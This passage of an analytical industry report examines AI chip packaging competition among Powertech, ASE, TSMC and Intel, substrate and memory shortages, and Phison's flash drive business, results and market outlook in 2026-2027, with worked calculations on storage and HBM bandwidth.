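Tsai claims that Powertech will be the first company to mass-produce AI products with panel packaging, but ASE is a strong rival. In May 2026, ASE's *Driving performance, scalability, and efficiency for next-generation compute workloads* (2026) announced an automated line for 310-millimetre panels, which ASE called an industry first, with production to start in the first half of 2027. A month later, ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said the company's first fully automated high-volume panel line would enter mass production by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce.

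ASE may have brought the date forward, or Wu may have meant a different line, since ASE has also worked with 600-millimetre panels. ASE would start about six months before Powertech if the earlier date is right, while the two companies could start within weeks of each other if the later one is. Wu said that equipment installation and qualification were going smoothly and that ASE planned to announce a formal milestone on an earnings call at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

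Powertech could still be first by a narrower definition. Its panel has 2.7 times the area of ASE's 310-millimetre panel, and ASE did not name an AI processor as its first product. ASE's line is for AI, high-performance computing, networking and gaming chips. If it starts with networking or gaming chips, Tsai's claim about AI products could still be true. His claim is weak if it means that no other company will be packaging advanced processors on panels by mid-2027.

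AMD wants a second panel supplier and has little reason to care which company wins. ASE already works with AMD on wafer-based EFB, and its new line also supports FOCoS-Bridge, ASE's own package with silicon bridges. But ASE could not quickly take over if P11 ran late, because AMD would have to requalify its processor on ASE's smaller panel.

### AMD's other packaging options

For 2027, AMD's most practical alternative is the wafer-based EFB that ASE and its subsidiary SPIL are preparing. It uses established equipment, but spare capacity is hard to find. Wu said that demand had almost immediately absorbed the capacity ASE built over the past few years (Wang, 2026, *ASE sees AI demand stretching packaging capacity into 2030*).

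ASE is expanding much more than Powertech. Taiwan News reported that ASE planned to invest NT$224 billion in 2026, about four and a half times Powertech's raised budget, and was taking over an Innolux factory with about 185,000 square metres of floor space. TrendForce counts around 15 new plants and expansion projects at ASE and SPIL, but they are meant to meet demand into 2029 and 2030, and many will come too late for AMD's 2027 processors. *AI fuels OSAT pricing power as chip packaging orders fill through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that customers quickly filled the capacity that packaging companies added in 2026, and that several chip designers have reserved more.

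TSMC is another source of that competition. TrendForce reported in August that TSMC had decided to send more of the chip-on-wafer step of CoWoS, in which chips are placed on the interposer, to ASE and other packaging companies. Some of this work may be for AMD's own GPUs, but much of it will probably be for Nvidia, and it could take up machines and engineers that ASE would otherwise use for EFB.

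Amkor, an American packaging company, is also adding 2.5D and high-density fan-out capacity in South Korea and Taiwan. It planned to spend $2.5 billion to $3 billion in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Amkor eyes triple revenue growth in 2.5D and HDFO packaging for 2026*. AMD did not name Amkor as an EFB partner in May. If AMD and Amkor have not begun qualifying the process, Amkor is more likely to help package a later processor than to replace P11 in 2027.

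TSMC's CoWoS capacity is much larger than Powertech's planned capacity. Investors' estimates cited by TrendForce put it at 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 220,000 by the end of 2027. One Powertech panel has the area of 3.7 wafers, so 5,000 panels a month equal about 18,600 wafers. TSMC's estimated increase in 2027 alone is more than four times that. But AMD has to share CoWoS capacity with Nvidia and others, and could not quickly move an EFB processor to CoWoS.

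TSMC is also developing its own panel process, called CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate). TrendForce reported in August that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the pilot line was under construction and that the technology and yield would need about another year before production for customers. The earliest plausible start is therefore late 2027. An earlier TrendForce report gave 2028 for mass production and named Nvidia as the likely first large customer. CoPoS could eventually take work from Powertech, because TSMC could then make the chips and package them on panels itself, but it will not help AMD if P11 misses its target by a few months.

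Intel's EMIB is already in production, and Intel offers it to other chip designers. However, Intel is AMD's main competitor in server CPUs, and AMD would have to redesign its package to use EMIB. EMIB also needs a more complicated substrate, and good substrates are currently hard to get.

### Substrate shortages

P11's modules need substrates too, so PiFO does not avoid the shortage. In Powertech's description of the process, as reported by TrendForce, the last step is bonding the module to a conventional ABF substrate. ABF, or Ajinomoto build-up film, is the insulating material between the copper layers of most high-end substrates. Brown describes PiFO as a glass-substrate technology, but he probably means the glass carrier that supports the panel during production.

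*AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that the supply of high-end substrates was likely to fall short of demand in 2026 and that the gap would probably widen in 2027 and 2028. Powertech plans to increase P11's output in those years. Nvidia has agreed to pay the substrate makers Ibiden (Japan), Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea) and Unimicron (Taiwan) in advance to expand, aiming to raise their capacity to 2.5 times its present level within three years.

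Unimicron is also one of AMD's three named substrate partners. Nvidia is helping to finance new capacity at Unimicron's Guangfu plant in Hsinchu, which should begin production in the second quarter of 2027 and reach full use by mid-2028. That timing suits P11 very well, but Nvidia will presumably have first claim on much of the new capacity. Wang reports that Nvidia is also in talks with AMD's other two partners, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB.

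AMD can still order substrates. Substrate makers do not want to depend on one customer in case demand for AI falls, and Wang writes that they are receiving orders from AMD, Intel and Broadcom, which are willing to share the risk of expansion. Part of AMD's $10 billion may therefore go to substrates. But AMD and Broadcom, the two companies that have booked P11, will compete for substrates with each other and with Nvidia.

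If P11 makes the 190,000 good modules in the middle estimate but AMD can get additional substrates for only 120,000, the other 70,000 would have to wait, with $350 million of chips inside them at the invented price of $5,000 each. AMD could take substrates from processors packaged at SPIL or ASE, but that would delay those processors and leave its total output unchanged.

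## Phison's part in memory supply, 2025 to December 2026

Phison's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times that of a year earlier, as AI companies bought more storage and flash prices rose. This growth does not ease the shortage of HBM, the memory used in AMD's GPU packages. Neither AMD nor Phison has announced a supply contract with the other.

### Controllers, drives and other companies' flash

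Phison supplies its controllers with firmware, the software that runs inside a drive. Its complete drives include the Pascari range for data centres. The largest Pascari drive, the D206V, holds 245.76 terabytes, almost eight times as much as all the HBM in a Helios rack.

Khein-Seng Pua, Phison's co-founder and chief executive, said in an interview with StorageNewsletter (*FMS 2026*, 2026) that Phison developed nearly all of its technology itself and did not depend on any one flash maker. If one supplier runs short, Phison can build drives with another's flash, although its engineers have to adapt the firmware and customers may want to test the drive again.

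A shortage of flash memory currently limits how many drives Phison can ship. In September 2026, 黃 (2026) wrote in *AI「存力」風暴核心*, an enthusiastic article about the company, that Phison could fill about 30 per cent of its orders. Buyers often order more than they need during a shortage, so the real gap is probably smaller.

When Phison buys more flash, other drive makers have less to buy, so its growth affects who gets the drives more than how many the industry can make. But Pua said flash makers also relied on Phison's controllers and firmware, so a shortage of those could delay drives even when there was enough flash.

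Phison also buys DRAM. Many enterprise drives use about a gigabyte of it per terabyte of flash to keep track of where data is stored. According to Borecraft's blog post *Phison revenue growth and NAND flash projections for 2026*, Phison has long-term agreements with six flash suppliers and two DRAM suppliers, and has paid some of them in advance.

### Where AMD gets its HBM

Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM in large volumes. AMD used HBM3E from Samsung and Micron in its MI350 accelerators, the generation before the MI455X. The MI455X needs the newer HBM4. Samsung is AMD's best-documented source for it, because their preliminary agreement, signed in March 2026, covers HBM4 for this GPU.

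Su's trip to South Korea in October was most likely about HBM for AMD's GPUs and ordinary DRAM for its customers' Venice servers, neither of which Phison could have supplied.

SEMI's *AI Power Constraints Drive System-Level Integration* (2026) listed Phison with Samsung, SK Hynix and Google among the speakers at a memory conference in Taiwan in September. SEMI also forecast that spending on equipment for 300-millimetre memory wafers would rise 29 per cent in 2026 to more than $50 billion. It attributed the rise to demand for HBM and DDR5, the current generation of ordinary DRAM. This suggests that flash was not the main target of the new investment.

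### What the drives do in an AI server

A server copies an AI model from its drives into the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) when it starts, when it restarts after a crash, or when the operator switches models. The GPU then reads the model from HBM, so a slow drive delays loading but doesn't slow the answers that follow.

Training uses drives to save checkpoints, copies of the model and its training state. If a GPU fails after three weeks, engineers can restart from the last checkpoint instead of from the beginning. With a common training method, each parameter needs 2 bytes for its working value, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs:

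1 trillion × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

One drive that writes 10 gigabytes per second would take 23 minutes to save this, and 100 of them working together would take 14 seconds. If the GPUs have to wait for the save to finish, faster storage gives them more time for training.

In inference, the main use is the KV cache. As a language model reads a text, it calculates two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token (a word or part of a word) in every layer. It uses them again for each new token it writes. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token, and each number takes 2 bytes:

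2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes per token

The cache for a document of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes. If a user asks a question about the document and returns an hour later, the operator can either recalculate the cache or load it from a drive. Recalculating it requires about 2 operations per parameter per token, which takes 14 seconds on a GPU that sustains 1,000 trillion operations per second. Loading it takes 2.3 seconds from a drive that reads 14 gigabytes per second. Loading saves less time if the GPU is faster and more time if the operator uses more drives.

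While the model generates text, the cache has to be in fast memory because the GPU reads it for every token. Reading 33 gigabytes from the MI455X's HBM takes 1.7 milliseconds. If the GPU read them from the drive instead, the user would wait more than two seconds per token.

Servers also use small boot drives, which hold the operating system. Phison's revenue from boot drives that use PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its drives, was 57 times as high in June 2026 as a year earlier, according to StorageNewsletter's *Phison* (2026), an edited company announcement. Phison did not publish the June 2025 figure, which may have been very small. Boot drives are relevant to AMD because Phison sells them for both general-purpose and AI servers, and AMD's EPYC processors go into both.

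### The time it takes to read 400 gigabytes

The MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4. Each stack has 2,048 data wires, and each wire carries 6.4 gigabits per second:

12 × 2,048 × 6.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 19,660 gigabytes per second

AMD rounds this to 19.6 terabytes per second. A 400-gigabyte model just fits in the GPU's 432 gigabytes of HBM, so it is a useful size for comparison. The speeds below are typical of the fastest drives for each PCIe generation.

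| Source of the data | Gigabytes per second | Time to read 400 GB |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 on one MI455X | 19,600 | 0.02 seconds |
| DRAM on one Venice processor | 1,640 | 0.24 seconds |
| Eight PCIe 5.0 drives together | 112 | 3.6 seconds |
| One PCIe 6.0 drive | 28 | 14 seconds |
| One PCIe 5.0 drive | 14 | 29 seconds |

HBM is 1,400 times as fast as one PCIe 5.0 drive and 700 times as fast as one PCIe 6.0 drive. Even if an operator used 700 PCIe 6.0 drives per GPU, the connections between the drives and the GPU could not carry data as fast as HBM does.

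The figures in the table apply to long, continuous reads. Drives compare even worse with DRAM on small, scattered reads, because flash takes tens of microseconds to deliver the first data and DRAM usually takes well under one microsecond.

### How aiDAPTIV+ uses flash to extend memory

Phison's aiDAPTIV+ combines software with a flash drive so that a computer can work on models too large for its GPU memory. Pua now calls it Pascari aiDAPTIV. Its original purpose was fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data:

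1. The software divides the model into slices, such as groups of layers.
2. It puts the slice that the GPU needs now in GPU memory, slices that it will need soon in DRAM, and the rest on the drive.
3. The GPU calculates with the first slice while the software copies the next one towards it.
4. When the GPU has finished with a slice, the software removes it from GPU memory to make room.
5. After the GPU has passed through the whole model, it works backwards through the slices to find out how each parameter should change.
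6. The software writes the updated parameters and running averages back to the drive, and the next round begins.

During inference, the software can also save the KV cache to flash and reload it when the same text comes up again.

This saves a lot of GPU memory. Fully fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes 980 gigabytes at 14 bytes per parameter, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. That would require 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. With flash, a small company can do the work on one or two GPUs and keep its data on site.

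Using the drive slows training. Reading 980 gigabytes at 14 gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds, and writing them back at 10 gigabytes per second takes 98, so each round of training keeps the drive busy for almost three minutes. The software can do some of this reading and writing while the GPU is calculating, especially if each round covers a lot of text. But 1,000 rounds would still keep one drive busy for about 47 hours.

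They would also write almost a petabyte. An ordinary 2-terabyte enterprise drive, rated for one full write a day over five years, can take 3.65 petabytes, so one project would use up more than a quarter of the drive's life. This is why Phison sells high-endurance drives for aiDAPTIV+.

The claims about inference are harder to assess. According to 黃, a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory can smoothly run a model of 120 billion parameters. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 60 gigabytes, so at least 28 gigabytes have to stay on the drive. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the PC has to read those 28 gigabytes each time, which takes two seconds.

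A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, would be much faster. If it used 5 billion parameters per token, the PC would need to read 2.5 gigabytes each time. With half of that on the drive, the wait would be about 0.09 seconds per token, or about 11 tokens per second, which is fast enough to read comfortably. "Smoothly" is plausible for some models, but 黃 doesn't name the model or give its speed, and the article cites no independent test.

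黃 also writes that aiDAPTIV+ costs 2,000 times less than HBM. This may be a comparison of whole systems, but it can't be one of price per gigabyte. A $5.5 million Helios rack costs about $76,000 per GPU. Even if all of that paid for the GPU's 432 gigabytes of HBM, the HBM would cost $177 per gigabyte, and flash would have to cost less than 9 cents per gigabyte. HBM accounts for only part of the rack's price, so flash would have to be far cheaper than that.

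Pua was more careful, telling StorageNewsletter that "HBM gives AI speed, while Pascari aiDAPTIV gives AI scale" and that Phison was not trying to replace HBM or DRAM. A customer with flash may need fewer GPUs. But AMD builds the same amount of HBM into every MI455X regardless of the buyer's storage, so aiDAPTIV does not help AMD make more GPUs from the same supply of HBM.

Demand for aiDAPTIV+ took time to develop. In November 2024, Phison (2024) said its software partners had developed fewer applications for running AI on a customer's own machines than it had expected. Phison began writing such software itself and introduced a PC for teaching people to train models. 鉅亨網 reported that by October 2025, PC makers were designing aiDAPTIV+ into machines with integrated graphics, which share the computer's ordinary memory. AMD and Intel both make processors with integrated graphics.

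### What connects Phison with AMD

AMD and Phison's best-documented cooperation is in PCs. The first consumer drives to use PCIe 4.0 had Phison's E16 controller and launched in 2019 alongside AMD's Ryzen 3000 processors and X570 motherboards. AMD needed fast drives to demonstrate its new platform, and Phison had a controller ready before its rivals. In 2022, the two companies promoted PCIe 5.0 drives with Micron. In both cases, the companies launched compatible products together, and PC makers and consumers bought the drives.

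In AI PCs, Phison has worked more visibly with Intel, AMD's main competitor. At the Computex trade fair in 2026, it announced a partnership with Intel to test how flash can help Intel-based PCs run larger models. Pua discussed the partnership in his August interview but did not mention AMD. In AI servers, the Taiwanese press names Nvidia as Phison's customer. Phison has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's AI servers, according to 三立新聞網's *AI改寫記憶體循環！與輝達合作 群聯潘健成給「定心丸」*, published in July.

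Phison's drives can work in AMD servers without any special arrangement, because both companies follow the PCIe standard. A server maker normally tests a drive in its own machine before selling the two together. If the drive passes, the server maker can call it validated, but this doesn't involve AMD buying anything or promising to. The customer usually chooses the brand of drive from the server maker's approved list.

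No supply contract between AMD and Phison is on public record, and Phison was not on AMD's May list of partners. Phison will have to compete with Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and other drive makers for any drive orders that come from AMD's server growth in 2027.

### Phison's results in 2026

In 2025, Phison had revenue of NT$72.7 billion and gross profit of NT$24.9 billion, according to its annual filing, Phison (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was higher than in all of 2025.

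| Quarter | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Gross margin | Net profit (NT$ billion) | Earnings per share (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 18.1 | 32.4% | 2.2 | 10.75 |
| Q1 2026 | 41.0 | 61.3% | 15.2 | 68.80 |
| Q2 2026 | 67.9 | 65.3% | 26.2 | 118.57 |
| Q3 2026 | 86.1 | 59.7% | 30.5 | 138.09 |

The 2025 figures come from a company release (Phison, 2025) and the first-quarter 2026 figures from a filing (Phison, 2026). The second-quarter results come from 黃, and the third-quarter results from 三立新聞網's *今年EPS上看464元！「這大廠」AI儲存商機旺 法人喊買目標價1800元*. The quarterly profits add up to NT$71.9 billion, matching the nine-month total in IT之家's *群联 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 719.38 亿新台币* (2026), so the press figures for the second and third quarters are probably right. Revenue for the nine months was NT$194.9 billion (about $6.2 billion).

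A 三立新聞網 headline published on 10 November, *搶占AI生態系大餅！「這記憶體大廠」業務暴增88% 今年EPS上看36.48元*, wrongly put Phison's potential full-year earnings at NT$36.48 per share. Phison had earned almost twice that in the first quarter alone. Its earnings per share for the first nine months were NT$325.49, and it ranked first among Taiwan's listed companies on this measure in the third quarter, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台股強彈1545點！最會賺錢12檔股票 群聯EPS 138元稱霸*. The ranking partly reflects Phison's small number of shares, about 221 million, because companies with more shares can earn much more in total and still rank lower.

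At its November results briefing, Phison said AI products had brought in 57 per cent of third-quarter revenue and 65 per cent of October's. Their revenue rose 88 per cent in the third quarter. This fits the 38 per cent share that 黃 reported for the second:

NT$67.9 billion × 0.38 × 1.88 ≈ NT$48.5 billion

That is 56 per cent of third-quarter revenue. AI revenue therefore grew by about NT$23 billion while total revenue grew by NT$18 billion, so other sales must have fallen. Phison decides what counts as an AI product, and a drive it sells to a cloud company may end up storing ordinary files. Even so, Phison is moving away from retail drives, where buyers choose mainly by price, and expects them to fall below 5 per cent of revenue.

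Phison also said it had secured more than 70 per cent of its supply for 2027. This is presumably a share of the flash it plans to buy, because a share of total customer demand would mean Phison expects to fill far more of its customers' orders than it did in September. The statement makes it more likely that Phison can keep shipping drives in 2027, but it includes no volumes or prices, and Phison has not set any of the supply aside for AMD servers.

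### Whether the flash boom will last

Flash makers have often gone through the same cycle. When prices are high, they build production lines, which takes about two years. Several companies' lines then start at about the same time, supply exceeds demand, and prices collapse until the makers cut production.

Pua argues that AI has changed this. He said in July that cloud companies would keep buying because they could not earn money from AI without storing the huge amount of data that inference produces. Investors had become nervous after a Chinese memory maker warned of risks, but Pua said that company mainly made NOR flash, a different product for small connected devices. He had bought 60,000 Phison shares in the first half of the year for more than NT$130 million, or about NT$2,170 each. In early November the shares closed at NT$1,650, 24 per cent below his average purchase price, even after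 rising by the daily limit.

There is evidence for continued demand. Phison had orders for some projects that extended into the first half of 2027. The American flash maker Sandisk had revenue in its March quarter three and a half times that of a year earlier. By the end of that quarter it had signed three multi-year agreements with firm financial commitments, and it signed two more soon afterwards, according to StorageNewsletter's *Sandisk* (2026). Such contracts make it more expensive for customers to cancel, though they may still try to renegotiate in a severe downturn.

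Supply also looks tight for most of 2027. Pua warned in May that a severe imbalance would push prices up (Han, *Phison targets AI storage and edge computing growth through Phison 3.0 strategy*). According to Borecraft, late 2027 is the earliest date for new flash factories. In October, the chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules and drives, also predicted a greater imbalance in 2027 and possibly a worse DRAM shortage (三立新聞網, *25年來最猛獲利！威剛前三季賺336億 EPS首飆破百元大關*). Both executives' companies gain when the memory they hold in stock rises in price, so their forecasts may be biased.

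TrendForce's figures, as 黃 quotes them, show contract prices for SLC flash rising by 130 to 150 per cent in the first half of 2026, with another 70 to 75 per cent expected in the second. SLC flash stores one bit per cell and makes up a small part of the market. Large enterprise drives usually store three or four bits per cell, so the figures are a limited guide to their prices.

A broker cut its rating on Phison to neutral in November because flash prices were rising more slowly and the PC market was weak. Slower price rises can hurt Phison even if prices don't fall. Suppose it buys flash for NT$100 and sells the finished drive for NT$250 after prices have risen, for a gross margin of 60 per cent. If the next batch of flash costs NT$200 and the drive still sells for NT$250, the margin falls to 20 per cent.

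Phison's gross margin dropped by more than five percentage points in the third quarter, mainly because the company was using more expensive flash. In December, a Taiwanese broker raised its rating of Phison to "buy", with a target price of NT$1,800, but it still forecast that the margin would fall to 55.25 per cent in the fourth quarter. It expected revenue to grow by only 1.7 per cent that quarter, after growth of 66 per cent in the second quarter and 27 per cent in the third.

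Phison's stock of flash and drives increases the risk. Borecraft puts the stock at NT$35.6 billion at the end of 2025 and about NT$50 billion in early March. By December it was about NT$100 billion, according to the report of the broker's upgrade, which treated the stock as an advantage. It is an advantage while flash is scarce, because Phison can deliver when others cannot. But if selling prices fell to 30 per cent below what Phison had paid, it would lose NT$30 billion, about as much as its third-quarter profit.

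Pua told StorageNewsletter in August that selling to many industries "does not remove cycle risk". The evidence better supports a shortage through most of 2027 than an end to the cycle, because the new factories have not opened yet. A price collapse would hurt Phison but make servers cheaper for AMD's customers.

### Fewer PCs and more memory for servers

In December 2026, AMD said it expected to ship fewer PC processors in 2027, which would free memory for servers. If PC makers build a million fewer machines with 16 gigabytes of DRAM each, they leave 16 million gigabytes for other buyers. A Venice processor with one 64-gigabyte module on each of its 16 memory channels uses 1,024 gigabytes, so the freed DRAM would be enough for:

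16,000,000 ÷ 1,024 = 15,625 processors

The memory makers would have to put the chips on server modules instead of PC modules, which is much easier than building a new factory. AMD would not necessarily benefit, because PC makers buy most of this memory themselves. The memory makers can sell whatever PC makers don't buy to any server company, including those that use Intel or Nvidia processors.

AMD would gain less memory for its GPUs, even if the memory makers switched the wafers to HBM and had enough equipment to stack the chips. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. The wafers freed by the same million PCs would therefore yield about 5.3 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 12,000 MI455X GPUs.

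Flash would become available too. A million PCs with 512-gigabyte drives use as much flash as about 2,080 of Phison's largest data-centre drives. Phison could buy some of that flash, but a weak PC market also reduces its sales of PC controllers. Phison told investors in November that it expected sales of AI PCs to businesses to take off in 2027. That could happen even in a shrinking market, if companies buy fewer but more powerful computers.
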